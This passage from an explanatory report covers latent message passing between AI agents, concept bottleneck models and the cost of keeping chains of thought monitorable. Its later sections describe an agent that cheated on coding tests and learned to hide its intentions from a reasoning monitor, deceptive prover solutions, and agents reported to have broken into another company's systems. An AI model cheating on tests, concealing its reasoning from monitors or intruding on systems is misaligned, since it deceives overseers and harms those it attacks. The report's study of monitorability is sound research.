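- An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at a model's input. A 2023 method called CIPHER sends a weighted average of embeddings, which here would be 60 percent "reader" and 40 percent "exporter".
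- Hidden states, also called activations, are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token and passes to the next layer.
- The KV cache stores the keys and values described earlier. To write a new token, the model compares a list of numbers called a query with every stored key, and the better a key matches, the more weight its value gets.

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, puts the capacity of a latent message at a thousand to ten thousand times that of text. Capacity is only an upper limit on how much information a message carries. The planner calculated its cache from the bug report, so by the data processing inequality the cache can't contain more information about the right repair than the report does. An executor that has read the report can gain only if the planner's cache is easier to use than its own. An executor that hasn't read it could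 gain much more.

### Copying a cache between identical models

LatentMAS, a 2025 method by Jiaru Zou and colleagues, connects copies of one model in a chain. In the bug-report example, a transfer would work like this:

1. The planner reads the report and stores keys and values for every token at every layer.
2. The planner can continue without writing words, by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input. Each such step adds an entry to the cache.
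3. Software copies the planner's cache and places it in front of the executor's, layer by layer.
4. The executor reads its own instructions and starts writing. It compares each new query with the planner's keys as well as its own, so it can use the payroll warning even though the planner never wrote a plan.

The cache needs no conversion because the planner and executor have the same weights, so the executor's queries match the planner's keys as well as they would match its own. The executor has in effect read the whole report without spending the time. But it loses the benefit of a short plan, because it carries the whole report through every round of editing.

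Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, tested how much of a cache the receiver needs. They used two copies of Qwen3-4B, kept some of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values, and set the rest to zero. When the receiver could also read the question, it solved 88.3 percent of GSM8K's school maths problems with 10 groups and 91.7 percent with all 288. Ten groups chosen at random did equally well, which suggests that the receiver was mostly solving the problems itself. When it couldn't read the question, its accuracy stayed low with 150 groups and reached 83.4 percent only with 250.

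### Why different models need an adapter

Two models with different weights store the same text as different numbers, and a small difference can be enough to make a cache useless. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters passages with the answers removed. It answered 18 percent of the questions, compared with 66.5 percent when it read the complete passages. When it could also use the cache of an identical model that had read the complete passage, it answered 55.5 percent. Training small adjustments to the receiving model raised this to 69.5 percent, which was not statistically different from the result for reading the complete passages, on a test of 200 questions.

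In a harder version, the receiver had four caches and only one contained the answer. It scored 55 percent with caches from identical models, and also with caches from a version further trained to follow instructions. With caches from a version specialized in programming, it scored 13 percent, worse than with no help. Yet the programming model's cache had a cosine similarity of 0.9933 to the receiver's own, compared with 0.9994 for the instruction-following model, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Caches from GPT-Neo, a model from a different family, did no better than a control without the answer.

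Keys are this sensitive because each key's weight depends on how its score compares with the others. If the right key scores 10 and another key scores 9, the right one gets 73 percent of the weight. If a slight distortion lowers the right key's score to 8, its share falls to 27 percent, and the model draws mostly on the wrong token.

Hidden states tolerate more distortion, since the model doesn't compare them with one another in this way before using them. Deng and colleagues overwrote the receiver's hidden states with those of an identical model, without training, and the receiver scored 56.7 percent, compared with 20 percent without help and 74.2 percent with the full passage. They describe the result as matching the full passage, but they base this on a score that counts only questions the receiver could answer from the full passage. The software also had exact information about which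 words to overwrite, which a real agent wouldn't have.

For models with different weights, developers usually train an adapter, a smaller network that converts one model's cache into another's. In Chen and colleagues' method, a transfer has five steps:

1. The sender reads the source text and stores its cache, without writing anything.
2. Software removes the sender's position marks. Many models record where a token stands by rotating the numbers in its key through an angle that depends on its position, and each model has its own convention.
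3. Software pairs layers at the same relative depth. If the sender has 36 layers and the receiver 40, the receiver's layer 20 gets the sender's layer 18.
4. For each group in the receiver's cache, one small network converts the keys and another the values. A learned number between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the group counts.
5. Software rotates the new keys according to the receiver's convention and places them in its cache. The receiver then writes its answer.

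The adapter first learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text. It then learns to produce caches from which the receiver writes correct solutions, with the question hidden from the receiver half the time. Because the message consists of numbers, gradients from errors in the answer can pass back through the receiver to the adapter, whereas a written plan would block them. The two models don't change, so this is far from full joint training.

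Chen and colleagues say an adapter for a receiver the size of Qwen3-4B has about 300 million parameters and works in one direction between two particular models. Ten different models that all exchanged caches would therefore need 90 adapters. The adapters did achieve results that smaller adjustments didn't, including transfer from a Mistral model to a Qwen model.

### The reported gains

Cache-to-Cache, a 2025 method by Tianyu Fu and colleagues, applies when both models read the same text. For each token, its adapter calculates a correction from the two models' keys and values and adds it to the receiver's cache. Since it works token by token, it can't connect a planner that has read a report to an executor that has read something else.

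Rossi and colleagues, who timed the text handoffs described earlier, also built a smaller adapter called Latent Cache Flow. It compresses each token's keys and values together into 128 numbers, whereas Cache-to-Cache converts them separately at full width. The smallest version they recommend covers only 9 of the receiver's 28 layers and takes up 13 MB. The Cache-to-Cache adapter for the same pair of models takes up 956 MB and has more than 40 percent as many parameters as the two models combined. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen receiver answered correctly with a 0.5-billion-parameter sender.

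| Questions | Receiver alone | Text | Cache-to-Cache | Latent Cache Flow (13 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 34.9 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 45.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 39.9 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 39.2 | 44.0 | 50.8 | 51.4 |

The text scores come from the original Cache-to-Cache paper, and Rossi and colleagues did not rerun them. The small adapter's only statistically significant lead over Cache-to-Cache in the table is on MMLU-Redux. Both models are tiny, and Rossi and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

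The claimed 8.5-fold speedup over text comes from the timed handoffs, in which each copy had read half the paragraphs for a HotpotQA question. These handoffs used a different version of the method, which condenses the sender's whole cache into one summary key and value per group so that the two models can read different texts. With the latent message, the receiver started answering after 48 milliseconds and was exactly right 25.3 percent of the time. With the longest text messages, it took 8.5 times as long to start and was exactly right 20.5 percent of the time. The latent method was about five times as fast as the shortest text messages.

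The pairs beat a single copy that read every paragraph, which was exactly right only 16.8 percent of the time. But Rossi and colleagues had trained the adapter on HotpotQA questions, while the models that read text had no such training. The researchers concede that they can't fully separate the transfer of information from the receiver's adaptation to the task.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports that the claimed gain for LatentMAS over the same team communicating in text averages 2.8 percent across nine benchmarks. On the tasks the paper examined, the original LatentMAS results ranged from 2.3 points better than text to 1.6 points worse.

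Chen and colleagues report the largest gains. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in all six sender-receiver pairings on six question sets, and only the sender could read the question. Their adapter beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of the 36 combinations. Text did best in the other three, all on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems.

The text messages in this comparison were strangely poor. Receivers that got text from a Qwen sender answered 19 to 24 percent of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four options. The same models get about 90 percent right when they can read the questions, so a sender that wrote "the answer is B" would have let the receiver do nearly as well. The Qwen senders' text probably left out the options or the letter of the answer. When a Mistral model wrote the messages, text scored 75.4 percent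 on ARC-Challenge and the adapter 77.1. Text scored higher on all three question sets that the adapter hadn't been trained on.

The experiment still shows that a cache can carry a whole question. Receivers solved 82 to 91 percent of GSM8K problems from the converted cache, without seeing the problems themselves. When the receiver could also read the question, the adapter beat text in 25 of the 36 Qwen combinations. All 11 losses were on general-knowledge and medical questions outside the adapter's training.

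### Swapping in the wrong message

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender worked out. The message might help in a general way, for example by making the receiver reason more carefully. Zhang and Emu tested this on LatentMAS by giving the receiver a message that the sender had produced for a different problem. This message had the same format and roughly the same length, so any remaining gain could not come from information about the current problem.

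On 60 problems from MATH-500, the right message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.00 points compared with no message, which is nine more correct answers. Wrong messages raised it by 8.33 points, or about five answers, so only 6.67 points depended on the content. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 12.50, and comes from a single run. For Qwen3-8B, the right message raised accuracy by 10.00 points and wrong messages raised it by 8.13.

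On GSM8K, the latent message seemed to do nothing for Qwen3-4B, with a total effect of −1.00 points. Wrong messages lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content restored 5.17 of those points. The right message was also no better than one the receiver generated itself with the same amount of computation, so the second agent added no detectable value.

Cheng and colleagues ran the swap with 500 questions and five random seeds per setting. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge with three sizes of Qwen3, and on MedQA's medical questions with Qwen3-8B, the right and wrong caches differed in accuracy by less than the 2.8-point gain LatentMAS had claimed. This conflicts with the 5.17 points Zhang and Emu found on GSM8K, but they used only 100 problems, so the larger sample is more reliable. On MedQA, filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using another question's cache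 lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a well-formed cache there, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about.

In these tests the receiver could read the question itself, but Cheng and colleagues also built a task it couldn't do without the sender. The sender read four invented statements, each pairing a name with a signal word (such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel"), and the receiver had to pick the name that went with a given word. Qwen3-8B was right in all 1,500 attempts with the matching cache, and 23 to 25 percent of the time when the sender's statements didn't contain the answer. Given another question's cache, it chose the answer that fitted that cache about 64 percent of the time, so it was using the cache's content even when that led to a wrong answer.

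They tested two other methods in a similar way. KVComm, which sends only some layers of the cache, transferred part of the information. They detected no transfer of question-specific content with the published Cache-to-Cache adapter, but this is less surprising because its designers meant it for models that read the same text. *Draft-KV* (2026) tests Cache-to-Cache on ordinary questions and adds another control, which averages the results of many wrong messages to isolate the effect of the adapter itself.

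Whether latent messages can beat well-written text is less clear. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Markus Wenzel, *Latent communication between language model agents* (2026), as finding that the latent channel matched text but never exceeded it. Their own trained receiver did about as well with the cache as when it read the passage. In one of Cheng and colleagues' results, Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, answered nearly every question when it read the invented statements as text, but 84 to 86 percent when it received them as a cache. Chen and colleagues found that latent messages did better, but they compared them with weak text messages.

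### Latent messages between diffusion models

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, found clearer evidence that content passes from one component to another. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and revises the whole answer over several passes. The message between agents is four lists of 128 numbers, or about a kilobyte, which is much smaller than a cache.

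In one experiment, two agents answered science questions with eight options, and each held one of the two facts needed. Without a message, the receiving agent was right 72.6 percent of the time. Exchanging messages in four rounds raised this to 80.8 percent, but messages from other questions lowered it to 46.8 percent, so merely receiving a message doesn't explain the gain. A single exchange just before the final answer worked best, at 87.8 percent, perhaps because each agent could first process its own fact without interference.

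The opposite schedule worked better in a lookup task, where one agent was told which of ten slots the team needed and the other had a table of codes. Exchanging messages in two stages produced the right code every time. A single late exchange produced it 10.8 percent of the time, because the agent with the table was never told which code to look up. When the researchers changed an entry in the table, the final answer always changed to match.

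Gazzaev and colleagues used labels to train these adapters separately for each task. They rewarded messages from which a classifier could recover the slot, the code or, for the science questions, the right option. The message may therefore partly indicate which option to choose, which would help explain why a wrong message does so much damage. They did not compare their channel with text, and a one-word text message would probably have been enough for the lookup task.

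### What the components give up

If the planner sent its cache, the engineer who approves each plan would have nothing to read. *Beyond tokens* calls readability the one decisive advantage of text, and reports that developers mostly use text where people need to oversee the work and use latent messages between agents. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) similarly notes that third parties can no longer follow the exchange when components pass internal states instead of text.

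A short plan also limits what the executor learns, and Drexler counted such limits as a way to control a system. A cache of the full bug report may contain the customer's name and account details, and people can't read the cache to check. Gazzaev and colleagues warn about this risk in latent messages.

Latent messages also tie components to particular models. A written plan works with any model that reads English, but a cache works only with an identical or very similar model, or with one for which somebody has trained an adapter. Replacing the executor can therefore require training a new adapter. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that training either model further can break a working connection. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't send or receive its cache.

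The messages are also large. Chen and colleagues' caches took up 27 to 30 MB for prompts of about 180 tokens, while the text messages took up 3 to 4 KB. At that rate, a 20,000-token context would produce about 3 GB. Sending it would take 24 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, twice as long as writing the 600-token plan in the earlier example, but a quarter of a second over a 100-gigabit-per-second link inside a data centre. Latent messages therefore save the most time between machines that are close together, or when the method condenses the cache as Latent Cache Flow does.

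### Reading a latent message

Researchers can find out some of what a latent message contains without translating it. Zhang and Emu's audit estimates whether a chosen fact, such as whether the sender solved the problem correctly, can be recovered from the message. Gazzaev and colleagues changed one fact in the sender's input and observed the receiver's answer to see whether the receiver relied on that fact. With both methods, researchers must decide in advance what to look for.

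Turning internal states back into words is harder. The words Billa decoded from a speech model's last layer, for example, lost details such as negations. In a plan, losing a negation could turn "do not change the date reader" into "change the date reader".

An engineer could also load the planner's cache into a second copy of the executor and ask it what was in the report about payroll. This might work well for single facts, since Cheng and colleagues' receivers answered simple questions from a cache almost perfectly. But the engineer would learn only about what she thought to ask, and the answers wouldn't show which parts of the cache the executor will act on.

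## What does it cost to keep the intermediate steps readable by people?

People can't read the caches that components exchange or most of what happens inside a single model. Some developers therefore make a model express an intermediate step in a form people understand, such as a list of named features or a paragraph of reasoning. A readable step works like an interface inside the model, so it can lose information as a plan or a transcript can. The tradeoff is whatever accuracy the model would gain, and whatever time or tokens it would save, without that step.

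The downside of keeping intermediate steps readable is easiest to measure in concept bottleneck models, because researchers can train a network with and without the readable step on the same data.

### Naming the concepts before the answer

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input x, c = g(x). The second, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, y = f(c). Given a photograph of a bird, g might output a white head, a grey back and pink legs, and f might predict that it is a herring gull. If the leg colour is wrong, a person can correct that entry and run f again.

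Similar designs go back at least to 2009, but Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave concept bottleneck models their name in 2020. They compared three ways of training the two functions:

- Independent training teaches g to predict concept labels that people have supplied, and teaches f to predict the answer from those same labels. The finished model then feeds f the predictions of g, including mistakes that f never met in training.
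- Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on the predictions of g, so f can learn to allow for the mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both functions at once to reduce the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. If λ is small, the network can sacrifice correct concepts for correct answers.

On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, the three methods misidentified the species 24.0, 24.3 and 19.9 percent of the time. An ordinary network did so 17.5 percent of the time, so the bottleneck raised the error rate by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. On X-rays of knees with arthritis, the bottleneck did not increase the error. The typical error in the severity grade was about 0.42 with sequential or joint training and 0.44 for the ordinary network.

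### Eight features of a sheep's face

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) report a more recent measurement in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* They trained models to judge how much pain a sheep is in from a photograph of its face. A farmer deciding whether to call a vet needs a reason as well as a score. Their bottleneck model therefore describes the face with numbers, one for each of eight states from a veterinary pain scale, such as a rotated ear or a partly closed eye, and predicts one of three pain levels from those numbers.

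Most of the 484 photographs show sheep that aren't in pain, so a model that always answered "no pain" would be right 69 percent of the time. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán therefore used Cohen's kappa, which would be zero for such a model. The bottleneck model scored 0.524, a network that judged pain directly from the images scored 0.609, and a model that combined the images with clinical phrases scored 0.578. The bottleneck model scored lower than the other two by 0.085 and 0.054, which is roughly one standard deviation of the scores across the five test sets, and the researchers don't claim that these differences are significant.

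The third model also seemed to give readable reasons, in the form of maps showing which phrases it had used for each part of the face and fluent sentences about clinical signs. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán tested these explanations by removing one phrase at a time. Removing a phrase changed the model's score for its chosen pain level by about 0.0001, while such scores were typically between 1 and 10. The phrases had almost no effect because the model could reach its answer from the images alone. Its higher kappa therefore doesn't show that a model can give real reasons with a smaller drop in kappa than a bottleneck causes.

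### When the concepts are enough

A bottleneck can leave accuracy unchanged if the concepts are a sufficient statistic for the answer. Suppose two species of gull differ only in leg colour, and the list of concepts leaves out legs. Even a perfect f can then only guess between them. If the two species make up a tenth of the photographs, in equal numbers, the model's accuracy is five percentage points lower than that of a model that uses leg colour. Adding leg colour to the concepts removes the whole loss. Doctors grade arthritis in knees from features such as bone spurs, which were also among the concepts in the 2020 experiment. That may be why the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy there.

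The second function, f, must also be able to use the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of an answer that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. Many bottleneck models use a weighted sum for f because people can read the weights. But if either concept alone pushes the sum over the threshold for "yes", the two together push it even further. The model then wrongly answers "yes" when both are present, even though the concepts fully determine the answer.

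De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, replace the single sum with several readable formulas and train a selector to choose one for each input. Users can choose which mathematical operations the formulas may use. De Santis and colleagues report that, with suitable operations, the formulas match the accuracy of an opaque model and remain readable.

However, the selector works from the original input, so its choice can carry information that the concepts don't. Choosing among eight formulas can convey up to three bits. In an extreme case with eight possible answers, each formula could ignore the concepts and be fixed to a different answer, so the selector alone would determine the result. Nothing suggests that the models of De Santis and colleagues do this, but a person would have to check the selector as well as the formulas.

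### Side channels and opaque teachers

Many developers recover the lost accuracy with a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that goes from the input to f alongside the concepts. If the list of concepts omits leg colour, the side channel can supply it. But the side channel can also supply the species, and then f may not use the concepts at all.

Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its side channel by running it a second time with the side channel replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the input. Their score is the share of answers that stay the same. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 60 percent. The statistical bound they use gives a margin of error of about four points either way, although they state two.

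Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the predictor was flexible enough to use them. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for differences between predictions made with and without the side channel. One of their models used a weighted sum to judge whether a celebrity in a photograph was young. Its accuracy was 84.94 percent without the penalty and 84.75 percent with it, while most of the weight moved from the side channel's unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. An accurate model that ignores its concepts is weak evidence that relying on them would lower accuracy, since training may not have rewarded their use.

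Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can narrow the accuracy gap without a side channel. The label on a photograph might be "husky", while an opaque teacher model might give 70 percent to husky and 25 percent to malamute, which teaches the student that the two breeds look alike. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used an opaque classifier to teach the last layer of a bottleneck model. Accuracy on 100 kinds of object rose from 82.27 to 85.47 percent, closing about a third of the gap to the teacher's 91.30. On 365 kinds of place, accuracy rose from 33.64 to 35.44 percent, closing only about an eighth of the gap to the teacher's 47.33.

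Tapli and colleagues first train the part that produces the concept scores, so the teacher can only help the last layer make better use of the information already in those scores. They caution that nobody has yet checked whether the distilled models use information that the concept names don't describe.

### Extra information inside the concepts

A concept score is usually a number, so it can carry more information than the concept a person reads from it. A person may read any score above 0.5 as "grey back", but a network could give one grey-backed species a score of 0.81 and another 0.84, and the part of the model that predicts species from these scores could learn to tell the two apart by the second decimal place. Researchers call this leakage. It makes a bottleneck seem to lose little accuracy by weakening the constraint that the bottleneck was supposed to impose.

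*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) tested for leakage by leaving relevant facts off the list of concepts. In one set of images, a robot arm holds an object and the model has to name the object's shape. The list included most other features of the scene but not the arm's horizontal position. The scores of an ordinary bottleneck model removed 28 percent of the uncertainty about that position, beyond what the true concepts revealed, compared with 35 percent for a network with no bottleneck.

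They then built a strict bottleneck. During training, a small extra function predicts each concept score from the correct concept label alone, and the model is penalized for any part of the score that the label can't predict. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the strongest penalty used for the strict version.

| Task | No bottleneck | Ordinary bottleneck | Strict bottleneck |
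|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of an object on a robot arm | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shape of an object in a coloured room | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Bird species | 77.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animal species | 91.6 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

An ordinary bottleneck appeared to barely reduce accuracy on any task. The strict version reduced it by 70 to 75 points on the two shape tasks, where the listed concepts reveal little about the shape, and by two to four points on the others. The loss would probably have been smaller with a fuller list, since the list included fewer than half of the available groups of bird attributes. With the mildest penalty, accuracy on birds was 78.3 percent, no worse than without a bottleneck.

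Leakage also undermines people's corrections. When Almudévar and colleagues replaced several predicted concepts with the correct ones, an ordinary bottleneck model sometimes made more mistakes, because the replacement removed the extra information that f had learned to use.

Tapli and colleagues found that the choice of concepts sometimes doesn't matter at all. In several popular designs, g and f are both linear, meaning that each only multiplies its input by a table of weights. Multiplying by two tables in a row is the same as multiplying by one combined table, so a wide enough middle layer doesn't restrict what the model can learn. A linear model that used random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as its concepts was still right more than 85 percent of the time on the 100 kinds of object. Adding a simple nonlinear step to g made the choice of concepts matter, and accuracy with meaningless concepts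 fell by about 25 points, though it remained far above the 1 percent expected from guessing.

The leak was visible in the sheep experiment. One state on the pain scale, a nose tensed into a long V, indicates severe pain and occurs only once in the dataset. Among eleven noses the researchers examined, the model labelled six as tensed in this way, although all six were relaxed, and it counted the label as evidence that the animal was *not* in pain. It had apparently found a visual cue that goes with healthy sheep and used the tensed-nose label to represent it.

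When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán trained the bottleneck without concept labels, kappa hardly changed (0.528, against 0.524 with labels), but the share of correctly named states fell from 80.1 to 10.9 percent. The pain score alone would not have revealed this drop. They also tried keeping information about the ears, eyes and nose separate until the model had named their states, so that the score for an eye described only that eye. This made the explanation more trustworthy and raised the share of correct names to 91.1 percent, but kappa fell to 0.446. That is 0.163 below the network that judged pain directly, a gap almost twice as large as the standard bottleneck's.

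Overall accuracy can be a misleading check on the concepts, because if only 5 of 100 apply to an image, a model that marks none of them is still right on 95. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, therefore count how many of the concepts a model marks as present really are present, and combine this with the accuracy of its answer and how few concepts it uses. They report that high answer accuracy often came with less accurate concepts. In their study with human participants, the combined measure tracked people's trust more closely than the standard measures did.

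### Reasoning in words

A list of eight states works for sheep, but nobody could list in advance every concept that might matter in a bug report. Language models can instead write their intermediate steps in ordinary sentences, called a chain of thought, which people can follow without first agreeing on a vocabulary.

Unlike a concept bottleneck, a chain of thought often improves accuracy. A transformer performs a fixed number of calculations for each token, so a long problem may need more steps than it can complete before the first word of its answer. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more calculations and a place to store partial results. But the model then has to fit each step into words, and choosing a word can commit it early to one option.

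In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that lets a language model reason without putting every step into words. Where the model would normally pick a word, it continues from its last hidden state, as agents can when they prepare latent messages. Training starts with written solutions and replaces the written steps with latent ones a few at a time.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On grade-school maths problems, the model answered correctly 42.9 percent of the time with written steps, 34.1 percent with latent steps and 16.5 percent with no steps. The written solutions took about 25 tokens and the latent ones about 8. On a logic task that required searching a network of statements for a path to the answer, it was right 97.0 percent of the time with latent steps, 77.5 percent with written steps and 76.7 percent with none. Hao and colleagues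 explain that a hidden state can keep several branches open, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

Requiring models to write their steps in words therefore helped with arithmetic and hurt with search. CODI, a 2025 method that trains the latent steps to imitate written ones, later matched written reasoning on the maths problems with GPT-2 but fell short with a larger Llama model. Other models run the same layers repeatedly before writing each token. Wenquan Lu and colleagues found that extra repetitions brought only small gains in a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, leaving it well behind models that write out their steps.

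These experiments used small models, and the largest developers don't publish comparable experiments. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody has confirmed latent reasoning in a leading commercial model. They expect competition to encourage it, because reasoning without words could make models faster and more capable.

### Leaving the words alone

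Chains of thought are useful to an overseer only if training hasn't taught the model to write misleading ones. Suppose a coding agent writes "I'll make the test pass by deleting it" and then does so. If developers penalize that sentence during training, the agent can avoid the penalty either by leaving the test alone or by deleting it without saying so.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied an agent that cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 95 percent of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 percent. When the researchers rewarded the agent for reasoning that looked innocent to the monitor, mild pressure made it somewhat better behaved and more capable. Under stronger pressure, it learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. The researchers recommended that developers not train strongly against the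 chain of thought, even though this means giving up some improvement, which they called a "monitorability tax".

This tax is hard to express in percentage points because it is the gain from training that developers chose not to do. A later OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, described a version that is easier to measure. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, so a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability and better monitoring by using more computation. The paper also found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not materially reduced monitorability.

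In late 2025, keeping reasoning readable seemed to require almost no sacrifice. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, used a language model to grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A solution in clear English that skipped its main calculation would score high on legibility and low on coverage.

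On difficult science, maths and puzzle questions, five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had scores that convert to 97.3–99.9% for legibility and 95.3–99.4% for coverage. The few lapses included DeepSeek-R1 switching into Chinese and final answers that the reasoning never supported.

These scores cover only questions that the models answered correctly, and Emmons and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones. On an easy question, a model may work out the answer internally and then write a justification that played no part in reaching it. High coverage doesn't prove that the text matches the calculation inside the model. The researchers also didn't test models that were trying to hide something.

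### Writing for a weaker reader

A solution written in plain English can still be too difficult to check. An engineer might understand every sentence of a plan but miss that one step breaks payroll. In a 2024 study using grade-school maths, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder for people to check.

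One remedy was a game between two models. A small "verifier" learns to judge whether a solution is correct. A larger "prover" is rewarded in honest rounds for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in deceptive rounds for wrong solutions that fool it. The verifier then learns from the deceptive solutions, so the prover's honest solutions have to hold up to closer checking. People with limited time also became better at judging the honest solutions, though the deceptive ones fooled them more often.

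The prover gained about half as much accuracy during this training as a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a "legibility tax". The prover loses its reward when a correct solution is too hard for the small verifier, so the training discourages methods that the verifier can't check.

In 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposed splitting the work between two models. A solver learns to find the right answer without having to be clear. A translator then learns to rewrite the solution so that a weaker model can check it, while keeping the same answer. The solver loses no accuracy, but the system has an extra model to train and run.

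The translation is a new text, not the reasoning that produced the answer. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But if an overseer wants to know why an agent deleted a test, a translator could supply a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the deletion. Translation can make results easier to check, but people who want to detect bad intentions still need the original reasoning.

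### What changed in 2026

The near-perfect scores of 2025 came from models that had to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, depended less on doing so. Davies and Bearman quote its system card, which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI released the model even though the set of tasks it can complete without any chain of thought had also "greatly expanded".

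Press reports said Astra uses a "looped" design, in which the model repeats layers to do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was "more challenging" to monitor than that of its past models, but was still legible and showed no spontaneous attempts at concealment. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

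Legibility scores alone would miss much of this change. Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring depends on five conditions:

- The model needs to write out its reasoning to solve complex problems.
- People can read the text.
- The text reflects the calculation that the model performs.
- A monitor can catch harmful behaviour from the text.
- The text reveals more than the model's actions do.

A model that can solve a problem internally may fail the first condition while still writing excellent English.

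The loss could be serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had between them reported evidence on all five conditions, but no single company had covered all five. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own private tests, so outsiders can't easily compare the models.

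What developers give up by keeping reasoning readable now depends on how much the model can do without it. Writing out the steps takes time and tokens, but it still improves accuracy on problems too long for a model to solve internally. When the model can solve a problem internally, written steps add little accuracy, and developers have a growing incentive to skip them. For planning and search, the small experiments suggest that a chain of thought can even do worse than hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra shows that a new model can internally solve many tasks that previously needed written steps, and on those tasks oversight would be the only reason for developers to keep reasoning readable.
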